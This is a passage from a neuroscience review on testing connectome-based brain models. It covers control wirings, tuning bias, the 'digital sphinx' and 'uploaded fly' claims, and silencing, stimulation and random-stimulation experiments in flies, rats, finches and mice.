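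The spread of a neuron's branches was a poor predictor of the size of its receptive field. Li gives the correlation as 0.19, which means that spread accounted for less than 4% of the variation. Modellers often assume that a neuron with widely spread branches responds to a large part of the scene. Seung had avoided this mistake with Dm3 by basing the receptive field on the synapses. One of the cells he shows extends across many columns but receives strong Tm1 input from only three.

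The recordings also challenge the more basic assumption that a neuron's response is the sum of its inputs weighted by their synapse counts. Currier found that such sums described the responses poorly. A few strong connections mattered more than their synapse counts would suggest. Li's summary defines a strong connection as one that supplies at least 5% of a neuron's input, and only about 10% of connections meet that threshold. The strong inputs to a neuron tended to resemble one another, and a model in which they dominated did better than the weighted sum for 28 of the 43 types.

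Given this finding, someone modelling the fly's visual system could focus mostly on the strong connections. That might be a mistake elsewhere. In the worm, as the previous section described, the connection that matters most for escaping a touch on the tail has only a handful of synapses.

Currier also found that cell types with similar connections did not necessarily have similar responses. This counts against the assumption that neurons with similar wiring share a function, which Matsliah and colleagues made when they sorted the optic lobe's neurons into types. Their types could still be right, because Currier compared different types with each other, and neurons of the same type have much more in common.

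These results also don't show that flyvis or Shiu and colleagues' model is wrong. Both simulate signals passing through many neurons and include thresholds, so they can produce responses that a single weighted sum can't. Thomas Clandinin told The Transmitter that connectome-based simulations may give a "sketch" of what a brain area does without being reliable about each cell. This seems about right for predictions based on wiring alone. Adding a few recordings can improve the predictions, as the T4c example shows.

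### Scoring the predictions

A match with recordings is more impressive when the prediction came first. Seung published his predictions of the Dm3 cells' orientations before anyone had measured them. Lappalainen and colleagues compared their model with 26 studies that were already available. They did not train the model on the recordings, but they knew that the circuit contained motion detectors when they chose motion as the task. Tuthill remarked in 2025 that most published models had made predictions about simple functions that researchers already understood. The harder test for flyvis will be whether its new predictions hold, such as that TmY3 cells respond to motion even though they get no input from any known motion detector.

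A fair score also excludes any cell whose recordings were used to fit or choose the model. If researchers use a recording from T4c to choose a group of flyvis models, they can't count T4c's preferred direction as a success, but they can still count Mi4 and Mi9. Cowley and colleagues chose the best of ten trained networks for detailed analysis, partly by how well it matched their recordings. New recordings would give a fairer estimate of how well that network predicts neural activity.

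The score should be reported with an upper and a lower reference point. The upper one is the noise ceiling, without which a reader can't tell whether a correlation of 0.5 reflects a poor model or an unreliable recording. The lower one is the score of a much cruder method, such as answering "no" for every cell type in the feeding experiment. For a claim about the connectome itself, the most useful comparison is with the same model given the wrong wiring.

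## Checking whether the measured wiring explains the model's success

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated worm brain that made a simulated fruit fly walk. The researchers took the worm's 302 neurons and their synapses from a connectome and attached them to a simulated fly body, which had 148 sensors for posture and movement and 42 simulated motors to move its six legs. They fed random mixtures of the sensor signals to the worm's sensory neurons. A separate artificial network turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the legs. They trained this network by trial and error, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies.

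The resulting walk was highly realistic, even though worms have no legs and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has in its whole body. Training changed only the network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and left the worm's part of the model as it was. Brunton and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing about worms or flies from the sphinx, and that a model can behave realistically without working like the animal.

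If the researchers had used a fly connectome, it would have been easy to credit the fly's wiring with the walk. One reviewer asked how they could have discovered that their model was meaningless if they hadn't known from the start. The usual test is to replace the measured wiring with a control (shuffled, random or another animal's wiring) and see whether the model does just as well.

The sphinx is an incomplete control of this kind, because Brunton and colleagues did not test a randomly connected network, though they expected one to work equally well. The reviewers asked for that test and for one with a shuffled worm connectome. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, so their wiring might also help with stepping, which is rhythmic too. The simulated worm neurons followed the rhythm of the steps, but Brunton and colleagues attribute this to signals from the moving legs.

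### The "uploaded" fly

The sphinx was a response to a more ambitious claim. On 8 March 2026 Michael Andregg, head of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced that it had "uploaded a fruit fly". Eon's video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean off virtual dust, and eating. Its brain was the model by Shiu and colleagues, in which all neurons have the same properties. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly without explaining the figure. It is probably the share of that model's predictions that agreed with experiments. The model had no body, so the figure would not measure how well the virtual fly behaves.

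Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The brain and body models exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and Eon used a handful of them. It chose by hand how their activity would affect speed, turning, grooming and feeding. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies then moved the legs. The simulated visual system shown in the video was "decorative", with little influence on behaviour. Eon also warned against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can produce everything a fly does.

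In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, objected that the body could hide the brain model's mistakes. If a body is already programmed to walk and groom, even a random signal can trigger something that looks like fly behaviour. The foundation wanted to see whether activity inside the model matched a fly's, for example in its compass. Srinivas Turaga, one of the scientists behind flyvis, similarly said in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed, telling The Transmitter that the model was not a full copy of a fly and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

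The sphinx does not exactly reproduce Eon's set-up, because its trained network had to produce the leg movements. In Eon's fly, the controllers produced them, and the brain model influenced when the fly walked, turned, groomed or ate. A fair control would therefore check whether Eon's fly still grooms when it is dusty and eats when it reaches food after its brain wiring is shuffled. Neither of Eon's posts reports such a test. The measured wiring might well do better than shuffled wiring, since Shiu and colleagues confirmed many of their predictions about feeding and grooming in living flies, but a video of a walking fly can't show this.

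### What a control wiring preserves

A common way to make a control wiring is to choose two connections and swap their targets, then repeat this many times. In the invented network of four neurons from the first section, A connects to B and C, which both connect to D. If we swap the targets of the connections from A to B and from C to D, A then connects to D, and C to B. Every neuron keeps the same number of input and output partners and, because both swapped connections have 20 synapses, the same number of synapses. But a signal from A can now reach D in one step instead of two.

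When the measured wiring outperforms a control, the meaning of that result therefore depends on what the control preserves. This table builds on one in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (Therianos, 2026).

| Control wiring | What it preserves | What a win for the measured wiring suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random connections | number of neurons and connections, sometimes total weight | Something about the wiring matters beyond its size. |
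| Shuffled weights | which neurons connect, and the total weight | It matters which connections are strong. |
| Swapped targets | each neuron's number of input and output partners | It matters who the partners are. |
| Swapped targets within cell types | also the number of connections between each pair of types | It matters which individual cells connect. |
| Swaps between neighbours | also, roughly, how far apart connected neurons are | The result does not just reflect a tendency to connect to nearby cells. |

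Therianos used several of these controls on a simulated fly larva brain with 2,825 neurons and no fitted parameters. The main control was 1,000 rewirings that kept each neuron's number of partners and total outgoing weight. These reproduced how strongly the network amplified its input. The ratio of its largest one-step amplification to its long-run amplification was 1.33 with the measured wiring, 1.31 on average with the rewirings, and 2.08 with random connections. But the rewirings did not reproduce where the activity went. When only a few input neurons were active, activity stayed within a fifth of the measured network, but spread through two-thirds of a rewired network and all of a random one. The difference remained when the control also preserved the connections between cell classes.

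In this simulation, exact wiring has little effect on how strongly the brain responds but a large effect on which neurons respond. A researcher who measured only the strength of the response would have concluded that exact wiring hardly matters.

Controls can also fail to preserve what they are supposed to. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) examined controls for maps that divide the human brain into 83 regions. One control, meant to preserve the total strength of each region's connections, scored only 0.88 on this, where 1 is perfect, while another method scored 0.9998.

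### When the shuffled brain wins

A control wiring may even perform better than the measured one. In *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, Park (2026) simulated animals that had to find food by smell. Their brains were either simplified fly connectomes or shuffled versions of them. After each population had evolved for 600 generations, the animals with shuffled brains outperformed those with connectome brains.

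The reason is that shuffling created direct connections, like the new one from A to D. In the measured wiring, only 0.012% of the output from smell-sensing cells goes directly to neurons that command movement. Two standard shuffles raised this to between 10.6% and 10.7%. Evolution could then use a short route from smell to movement, which helped in this simple world. Blocking the sense of smell lowered the shuffled brains' fitness by more than 0.6 points, but the connectome's by only 0.03.

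Park then made controls that kept every connection leaving a sensory cell or arriving at a movement neuron and shuffled only those in between. The average difference between these controls and the connectome almost disappeared. Fitness rose steadily as Park added shortcuts to the connectome itself, from 2.37 with none to 2.93 when a tenth of smell output went directly to movement neurons. Rewiring the same kinds of connection without creating shortcuts had almost no effect.

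These differences appeared late in evolution. Park's planned main measure, fitness averaged over all 600 generations, showed no clear difference between the connectome and any control. But the experiments with added shortcuts are good evidence of why the standard shuffles did better. They don't show that real flies would benefit from such shortcuts, because a fly does many things the simulated animals never had to do.

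### How tuning can favour the measured wiring

A control wiring can also perform worse because nobody tuned the model to suit it. Modellers often adjust a model's physiological parameters until it works with the measured wiring. If they then substitute a shuffled wiring without readjusting the parameters, the comparison favours the measured wiring.

This invented example has four equally plausible parameter settings. Each model scores 0.9 when it works and 0.5 when it fails, which is no better than guessing.

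| Setting | Measured wiring | Control wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two wirings are equally good, each with an average score of 0.7 and a best score of 0.9. But a modeller who keeps only the settings at which the measured wiring works will keep settings 1 and 2. In those settings the measured wiring averages 0.9 and the control averages 0.7, so the measured wiring appears better by 0.2 only because the modeller selected settings that suit it.

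Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, proves that selecting settings by the measured wiring's score can never favour the control when the wirings are equally good in this sense. If the scores follow a bell curve, the size of the bias is:

bias = σ × (1 − ρ) × λ

Here σ is how much the scores vary between settings, ρ is the correlation between the two wirings' scores, and λ grows as fewer settings pass the test. In the example, σ is 0.2, ρ is 0, and λ is 0.8 because half the settings pass. The formula gives a bias of 0.16, fairly close to the actual 0.2 even though these scores don't follow a bell curve. If only a tenth of the settings passed, λ would be about 1.75 and the bias would more than double.

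Liu therefore compared wirings in three ways:

| Comparison | How the modeller chooses parameters | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tuning | Find settings at which the measured wiring works, then use them for the control too. | whether parameters that suit one wiring also suit another |
| Separate tuning | Find the best settings for each wiring. | which wiring can do better |
| Restricted tuning | Find the best settings for each wiring among those consistent with measurements from real animals. | which wiring does better with realistic physiology |

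Liu also measured the bias by labelling one shuffled wiring "real" and comparing it with others shuffled in the same way. With shared tuning, the mislabelled wiring did better than the others on average for all six kinds of shuffle. In one test of the fly's compass, this bias was 0.18, a large part of the measured wiring's apparent advantage of 0.42.

### Two claims that survived and one that reversed

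Liu applied these comparisons to the fly's mushroom body, which stores memories of smells. The model had to learn 60 smells in sequence, each paired with reward or punishment, before being tested on all of them. One set of dopamine neurons signals reward and another signals punishment, and the two sets mostly act on different output neurons. In the control, Liu mixed up these connections. The measured wiring outperformed the control by 0.22 with shared or restricted tuning and by 0.40 with separate tuning, so keeping reward and punishment signals apart seems to help the model learn.

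The layout of the compass also passed, but only on two of the three comparisons, because Liu had no measurements with which to restrict the compass's parameters. The measured circuit could hold a bump of activity in darkness at 42% of 400 parameter settings. When the whole circuit was rewired, in either of two ways, it never held the bump. Scrambling just one set of connections did less damage. When tuned separately, those circuits scored 0.70 and 0.75 for memory, compared with 0.88 for the measured circuit.

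The compass model seems to need the measured wiring to form a ring-shaped bump when only a few parameters can change, but not to retain a heading in general. Yad and Nabila report that Yad, in an earlier study, trained the model far more flexibly than Liu did. In that study, the measured wiring retained a heading better than 24 of 30 rewirings that kept each neuron's number of partners, which is not enough to rule out chance. In one test of tracking turns, all 30 rewirings did better. With enough tuning, other wirings can apparently retain a heading, though they don't arrange it on a neat ring.

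The third claim was about how the Kenyon cells, which respond to smells, connect to the output neurons. As a control, Liu randomly reassigned these connections among all the Kenyon cells.

| Comparison | Measured wiring's score minus control's |
|---|---|
| Shared tuning | +0.09 |
| Separate tuning | +0.09 |
| Restricted tuning | −0.09 |

The result depended on one subtype of Kenyon cell, α′β′. These cells make up 17.7% of Kenyon cells and seem to be the most excitable, so they should make up more than 17.7% of the active ones. But the measured wiring worked best when they made up less. The control wiring mixed up the subtypes' connections, so its performance did not depend on which subtype was active. Tuning the model until it worked therefore favoured unrealistic settings at which the measured wiring did well. Tuning each wiring separately did not fix this, because the measured wiring could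 still be tuned to those settings.

Recordings from flies give a more exact figure of about 44% for the α′β′ share of active cells. On average, a smell activates about 30% of the 917 α′β′ cells, 10% of 1,771 cells of a second subtype and 7% of 2,489 cells of a third, or roughly 275, 177 and 174 cells. When Liu set the model close to this share, it met the standard for learning with the measured wiring at only one of 120 parameter settings, compared with 34% of them for the control.

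Real flies learn smells with this wiring, so the most likely explanation is that the model lacks something the fly has. Liu therefore treats the result as a failure of the model, not as evidence that the fly's wiring is poor. The failure also casts some doubt on the dopamine result, which comes from the same model with smaller shares of α′β′ cells.

### Starting from the wrong parameters

The result of retraining the model on each wiring can depend on where training starts, so retraining may not remove the unfairness. Liu showed this dependence by rotating the wiring of flyvis, the family of motion-vision models, by 180 degrees. The rotated network detects motion just as well, but its output has the directions reversed, so only the decoder that reads its activity needs to change. With a suitable decoder, its error was 5.36, compared with 5.25 for the original.

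When Liu kept the original decoder, the nearly equivalent wiring had an error of 7.01, worse than the 5.77 a model would get by always answering "no motion". It also looked worse than a wiring whose spatial pattern Liu had scrambled, which had an error of 5.74. After 20,000 further training steps, its error was still slightly higher, at 5.60 compared with 5.47 for the scrambled wiring.

In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) found a similar effect when training flyvis to recognise the direction of moving edges. Starting from parameters trained on the connectome, the network with the measured wiring had an error of 0.514 after five training steps, compared with 0.698 for one with random connections. The difference almost vanished when both started from the same random parameters. The connectome also appeared to have the advantage of lower activity,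 but this disappeared under a stricter control that preserved each neuron's number of partners.

This is good evidence that the early lead came from the starting point. We can't infer much from it about which wiring would do better after full training, because Dhiman stopped after ten steps. The stricter control also kept at least two-thirds of the original connections, since it made 250,000 swaps among about 1.5 million connections and each swap changes two.

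### Does structure alone support vision?

Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo made a strong claim for wiring in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (October 2026). They showed pictures to a model of the fly's eye and passed the signals through the whole-brain connectome for three steps. They then used the average activity of the Kenyon cells to choose between two answers. The model had to distinguish blue from yellow, circles from stars, and larger from smaller numbers of dots.

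All versions of the model were nearly perfect on colour after training. With the measured wiring, the model got 64% of the shapes right, where guessing would get 50%. On the number task, it was right 64% of the time when one colour had 1.5 times as many dots as the other, and 85% when it had five times as many. Flies and people also find larger ratios easier. The comparison with four control wirings was mixed:

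| Control wiring | What it preserves | Accuracy on shape and number, compared with the measured wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Targets chosen freely | each neuron's number of outgoing connections | higher |
| Targets chosen freely, then connections removed | total length of wiring | higher |
| Synapses shuffled among pairs of neurons equally far apart | total length and the mix of short and long connections | lower |
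| Synapse counts shuffled among each neuron's existing partners | who connects to whom | lower |

Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is efficient, because it beat the controls with a similar mix of short and long connections. They also call it the most accurate "at matched wiring cost", but the second control has the same total wiring cost and was more accurate.

The study does well on one of Liu's standards, because it trained each wiring separately under the same rules, but it does poorly on several others. "Structure alone" is misleading, because training set a separate strength for each of millions of connections, whereas flyvis has 734 trained parameters. Training could also turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one, which discards what researchers know about the fly's transmitters. No physiological measurements constrained the result. The model did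 get 92% on colour without any training of its connections, but blue and yellow activate different cells in the eye, so this task required little of the wiring.

The controls have problems too. Correig-Fraga and colleagues made only one wiring of each kind, so they can't tell whether another shuffle would have performed better than the fly's wiring. They measured a connection's length as the distance between the two cell bodies, which in flies are often far from the synapses. When they chose targets freely, signals reached almost every neuron by the second of the three steps. As with Park's shuffles, these controls may have performed better than the fly's wiring because of their shortcuts.

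The study shows that a network with the fly's connections can do these tasks when the connection strengths are trained freely. There is only weak evidence that the fly's particular wiring is unusually good at them.

### A checklist for "the real wiring wins"

- Could a trained decoder, or a body with built-in movements, have produced the behaviour with almost any wiring?
- Which properties does the control preserve, and has it gained or lost short routes between senses and muscles?
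- How many control wirings did the researchers make, and how much of the original wiring did each one change?
- Did they tune each wiring separately, from a starting point that favours neither?
- If they label one shuffled wiring "real", does it also win?
- Does the measured wiring still win when the parameters match measurements from real animals, and does the model still work there?

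## Testing a functional claim by silencing and stimulating neurons

Control wirings can show whether the measured connections matter in a model, but to find out whether particular neurons matter in an animal, researchers have to interfere with them. Pugliese and colleagues traced the walking rhythm of their simulated fly to three neurons. An experimenter could silence those neurons in a walking fly to see if it stops, or stimulate them in a resting fly to see if it starts walking. Only recording their activity would give weaker evidence, because something else might drive both the neurons and the legs.

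### The tools

| Tool | How it works | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | A cut, suction, heat or a toxin destroys the tissue. | permanently |
| Drug, such as muscimol | The drug imitates the inhibitory transmitter GABA. | minutes to hours |
| Cooling | Cold suppresses activity in the area. | minutes to hours |
| Chemogenetics | Neurons carry an engineered receptor, and a drug acts on it. | minutes to hours |
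| Optogenetics | Neurons carry a light-sensitive protein, and light switches them on or off. | milliseconds or longer |

A knife cut also severs fibres passing through to other areas. According to *A robust role for motor cortex*, toxins such as ibotenic acid kill cell bodies but leave these fibres intact. Muscimol suppresses every type of neuron it reaches, as *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* explains, whereas optogenetics can target one cell type.

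It is also hard to silence exactly the right area. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* points out that researchers may overestimate their target's importance if they also silence neighbouring tissue, and may underestimate it if they miss part of the target. These tools also act on neurons, not on single connections. *Connectomes* says that manipulating individual synapses at scale in living animals is still an aspiration.

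Each possible result suggests an obvious conclusion, but there is usually another explanation.

| Result | Obvious conclusion | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing stops the behaviour. | The neurons help produce it. | Silencing them disrupted another region, which produces it. |
| Silencing changes nothing. | The neurons play no part. | Other neurons can do the same job. |
| Stimulation triggers the behaviour. | The neurons normally trigger it. | The stimulation was unlike their natural activity. |
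| Stimulation changes nothing. | The neurons play no part. | They work only in combination with others. |

Silencing or stimulating neurons may also change a behaviour indirectly, through a side effect. One team reduced aggression in mice by activating cells in the hippocampus, and at first concluded that these cells could suppress aggression. They later found that the treatment also caused muscle jerks, which were probably why the mice fought less.

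### "Necessary" and "sufficient"

Researchers often call neurons necessary for a behaviour if silencing them stops it, and sufficient if stimulating them triggers it. Yoshihara and Yoshihara argued in 2018 that because "necessary and sufficient" means something else in logic, biologists should drop the phrase in favour of "indispensable" and "inducing". In logic, having four equal sides and four equal angles is necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, so every square has them and every polygon that has them is a square. But a neuron that passes both tests may not be active every time the behaviour occurs, since other neurons might trigger it too.

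Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that biologists use "necessary and sufficient" as shorthand for the results of two experiments. Biologists who call a gene sufficient don't mean that it would work alone in a test tube. But Anderson and Sternberg accept that the phrase is ambiguous for a group of neurons, because the cells that trigger a behaviour may not be the ones whose silencing prevents it. Even with the single pair of neurons that controls feeding in the fruit fly, activating one might be enough to start feeding, while stopping it might require silencing both. *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018) cites a count of only three neurons that meet the strict criteria, one each in a lobster, a sea slug and a fruit fly.

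"Sufficient" is probably more misleading than "necessary". According to an essay in The Transmitter, any complex behaviour needs many conditions that are sufficient only together, and neuroscientists almost never know all of them. In the crab's stomach, for instance, the effect of stimulating a neuron could depend on which neuromodulators are present.

*Causal circuit explanations of behavior* (Gomez-Marin, 2017) raises a more basic objection. When experimenters trigger a behaviour by stimulating neurons, they do so under conditions they set up, and the animal may normally produce the behaviour in another way. Even if the animal normally produces it the same way, knowing that a cat stops chasing mice when certain neurons are silenced does not explain the chase. Gomez-Marin thinks neuroscientists also need a theory of the behaviour itself.

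Researchers can settle the dispute about words by reporting what they did and what happened, but that would not answer Gomez-Marin's objection. Silencing and stimulating a neuron can show that it contributes to a behaviour, as with the worm's touch cells, but not what it computes or why it evolved. Anderson and Sternberg claim less for these tests than the phrase suggests, calling them "a critical first step, not a solution".

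### Two neurons that can do the same job

Suppose neurons A and B both excite a third neuron, M, which makes a muscle contract. A touch makes A and B each send M an input of 10. Whether M needs both inputs depends on its threshold, the smallest total input that makes it fire.

| Silenced | Input to M | If M's threshold is 8 | If M's threshold is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 20 | contracts | contracts |
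| A | 10 | contracts | no response |
| B | 10 | contracts | no response |
| both | 0 | no response | no response |

With a threshold of 8, the two neurons are redundant. An experimenter who silenced them one at a time would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that neither matters. With a threshold of 15, silencing either one eliminates the response. The wiring is the same in both cases, and a connectome does not record the threshold.

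Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, classify neurons by what happens when researchers remove them from a simulation alone and together. If the intact circuit works perfectly, their measure for a pair is:

interaction = damage from removing both − damage from removing A − damage from removing B

If 0 means no damage and 1 means complete failure, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the low threshold and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the high one. Mahdavi and colleagues call a neuron critical if the task fails without it, and synergistic if the task succeeds without it but fails without both it and its partner. They call all other neurons dispensable or inert.

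Mahdavi and colleagues applied these ideas to Pugliese and colleagues' simulation of walking. The reduced version of that circuit has 148 neurons: one stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons, and three that seem to generate the rhythm. Mahdavi and colleagues tried 32 new sets of parameters, and the circuit produced a rhythm with all of them. When they removed any one of the three neurons, it produced no rhythm with any of the 32 sets. Replacing one of the three with the matching neuron from the other side of the body didn't restore the rhythm.

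However, a fourth neuron could partly replace one of the three. Removing the original neuron caused damage of 0.91, but adding the fourth in its place reduced the damage to 0.08. So the original neuron is critical if the limit for acceptable damage is 0.05, but not if the limit is 0.1 and the fourth neuron is present. The smallest working circuit also depended on how a successful rhythm was defined. Mahdavi and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit under each of two definitions. Excluding the stimulated neuron and the motor neurons, which they always kept, the two circuits contained 11 different neurons in total and shared only 3. All these results come from a simulator and may not hold for a fly.

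Shiu and colleagues tested 106 cell types for their effect on feeding, and testing every pair of those types for redundancy in an animal would take 5,565 experiments. Most pairs would probably show no interaction, since the 24 pairs that Mahdavi and colleagues chose at random in the walking simulation had an interaction of exactly zero. A connectome could shorten the search by showing which neurons connect to the same target.

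The primate eye-movement system is a well-studied example of redundancy. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus each connect directly to the circuit that moves the eyes, and stimulating either one makes the eyes jump. According to *Methods matter*, losing one area causes only temporary problems, but losing both causes lasting ones. Similarly, *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that silencing two motor areas together in mice often impaired the animals more than silencing either alone. The two areas might have been doing the same job all along, or other areas might have compensated for the silenced one.

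Other neurons can begin to compensate as soon as some are silenced. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment on animals that had received cocaine in a particular place. In part of the hippocampus, 6% of cells had been active in that place. When researchers silenced these cells with light, a separate group of previously quiet cells became active.

### When sudden silencing misleads

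Silencing can also make an area look more important than it is. Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard discovered this by chance, according to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*. The researchers had found that injecting muscimol into a rat's motor cortex stopped the rat from performing a task. In one rat, Ölveczky accidentally damaged the area during the injection, so he decided to destroy it completely to see whether the effect was the same.

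The resulting study, *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015), tested rats that had learned to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Muscimol severely disrupted this skill in all five rats. Yet in earlier work, rats performed normally 5 to 10 days after permanent lesions of the motor cortex, although the lesions covered a larger volume than the drug probably reached. One rat went through both procedures. It did badly with the lowest dose of muscimol but performed as well as before 10 days after a lesion. Brief stimulation with light also disrupted the skill in five other rats, even though the same light caused no visible movement when they were resting.

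The lesioned rats had no chance to practise before the test, so they probably had not relearned the skill. Otchy and colleagues suspected that suddenly silencing the motor cortex had disturbed other regions, which could perform the task without the motor cortex once they had adjusted. Too little was known about the circuits for the rats' skill to check this, so the team tested the idea in zebra finches.

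An adult male zebra finch sings a song that hardly varies. A brain area called HVC controls the song's timing and receives excitatory input from another area, Nif. When Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif in five birds, the birds' songs were almost unchanged when they next sang, two days later. When the team silenced Nif in five other birds with the drug muscimol, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without HVC. Injecting the same dose outside Nif and closer to HVC had no effect, so the change in song was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

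The team then destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif on that side, HVC's activity dropped sharply and then recovered over the following hours. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing was back to normal by the third. The more of Nif a bird lost, the more HVC's activity was initially disturbed. In a simulation of HVC, neurons that became more excitable after losing their input restored the song in a similar way.

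Otchy and colleagues therefore distinguish between permissive and instructive roles. An instructive area supplies information essential to a behaviour. A permissive area doesn't, but the behaviour still stops when the area is suddenly silenced. Anderson and Sternberg illustrate a related distinction with a car, which needs both petrol and an accelerator pedal to move. Only the pedal is instructive, because pressing it harder makes the car go faster, while adding petrol to a half-full tank doesn't.

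Anderson and Sternberg point out that an animal may take days or weeks to recover from a lesion, which gives other circuits time to take over, so a lesion that has no effect shows only that the area is not essential. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* adds that a lesion can also make connected regions degenerate. For the finches, Otchy and colleagues' explanation is convincing because they recorded HVC failing and recovering. It is less certain for the rats, because they did not record from the regions that the motor cortex affects.

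Wolff and Ölveczky, two members of the team, later reviewed the assumptions behind such experiments in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations* (2018). They warn that the results are especially hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network. One practical response is to compare the effects of silencing an area for different lengths of time. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles* proposes a three-stage method that uses light to do this. If a behaviour stops at first but recovers while the area is still silent, the area probably wasn't supplying anything irreplaceable.

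### Measuring effects with random stimulation

Synapse counts only suggest how strongly neurons affect one another, so in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Dean Pospisil and his colleagues propose measuring these effects by stimulating neurons at random. They call a map of the effects the effectome.

Ordinary recordings can give the wrong answer because neurons share inputs. Suppose an experimenter records neurons X and Y, while an unrecorded neuron, Z, excites both. A laser that switches on and off at random excites only X, adding 10 spikes per second to its rate. Z adds 10 spikes per second to both X and Y. In the last column, each spike in X also adds 0.3 spikes to Y.

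| Laser | Z | X's rate | Y's rate if X has no effect | Y's rate if X's effect is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| off | on | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| on | on | 20 | 10 | 16 |

If all four situations are equally common, X and Y have a correlation of 0.71 even when X has no effect on Y. Fitting a straight line to their rates would give an estimated effect of 0.5 when the true effect is 0, and 0.8 when it is 0.3. Recording for longer wouldn't help, because Z would still be driving both neurons.

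The laser offers a way around this:

effect of X on Y = cov(L, Y) / cov(L, X)

L is the laser, and cov, or covariance, measures how much two quantities vary together. For a laser that is either on or off, the formula divides the average change in Y when the laser is on by the average change in X. X's average rate rises from 5 to 15. In the last column, Y's average rises from 6.5 to 9.5, so the effect is 3 / 10 = 0.3. In the column before it, Y averages 5 whether the laser is on or off, so the effect is 0. Z no longer matters because it is active equally often in both conditions.

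Statisticians call L an instrumental variable. L must be independent of everything else that affects the neurons and must affect Y only through X. If stray light from the laser directly raised Y's rate by 2, the estimate would be 5 / 10 = 0.5 instead of 0.3. Pospisil and his colleagues also measure Y one short time step after the laser, to separate direct effects from signals that pass through other neurons. Randi and colleagues' stimulation atlas of the worm did not separate the two.

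A fly's brain has more than 10 billion pairs of neurons, so estimating every effect from scratch would take an impractical amount of data. But very few of those pairs are connected by a synapse. The researchers start by assuming that unconnected neurons have almost no direct effect on each other, and that the effect between connected neurons is roughly proportional to the number of synapses between them. They can revise either assumption if enough data contradicts it.

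They tested this on a simulated brain of 121,327 neurons by stimulating one neuron and estimating its effects on all the others. For the same amount of data, the error was at least ten times smaller with the connectome than without it. But the main test favoured the connectome, because unconnected neurons in the simulation never affected each other directly. In a real fly, they might do so through neuropeptides. The method should still detect those effects eventually, but the connectome would not help.

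The connectome can also suggest which neurons to study first. Pospisil and his colleagues looked for patterns of activity that would keep their shape as they grew or faded, assuming that neurons affect each other in proportion to their synapse counts. The ten strongest patterns involved an average of only about 50 neurons each. One of them matched a circuit that other researchers had proposed for comparing motion seen by the two eyes. But there may be many such patterns to study, since the thousandth was still about a tenth as strong as the first.

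The experiment would require selecting a small group of neurons, stimulating each one independently, recording their voltages and finding each one in the connectome. In 2024 the technology for each step existed, but nobody had combined all the steps in a fly. Even if someone did, the estimates would describe the effects of small changes in one state of the brain, which might differ when the fly was hungry or asleep.

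### Predicting experiments the model has not seen

The teacher and student networks showed that a model can match recordings and still be wrong about the effect of silencing a neuron. A team in Lausanne and Vienna studied this problem with two simulated circuits. Each had two areas, A and B, which either both responded to a stimulus or both stayed quiet. In one circuit, A sent signals to B but received none back, while in the other, signals went both ways. Recordings of the two circuits looked almost identical, but silencing B would distinguish them because it could affect A only in the circuit where B sends signals to A.

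The team fitted two kinds of model to the recordings. In the standard kind, any neuron could excite some neurons and inhibit others, anywhere in the network. The other kind followed some rules from biology. Its neurons fired spikes, and each was either excitatory or inhibitory. Inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area, and connections between areas were sparse.

The standard models matched the ordinary recordings better than the biological models did, but were much worse at predicting what happened when the team silenced or stimulated area B. Their predictions of the change in response frequency were off by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the biological models. When the team silenced B, the standard models predicted that A would respond every time, but the real change in how often it responded was small or zero.

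The researchers then used real recordings from mice that had learned to lick for water after feeling a whisker move. They fitted the models to 1,500 neurons from six brain areas, without any data from silencing experiments, and predicted how silencing each area would change how often the mice licked. The biological models' predictions were wrong by an average of 16 percentage points. The standard models did significantly worse, although they had again matched the ordinary recordings better.

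The rules that helped most were that each neuron either excites or inhibits, and that inhibition stays within an area. This makes sense because the experimenters had silenced each area by exciting its inhibitory neurons with light. In a model whose inhibitory neurons reach other areas, the same stimulation would silence those areas too. Making the neurons spike helped only slightly. The biological models still tended to underestimate the effect of silencing three of the six areas.

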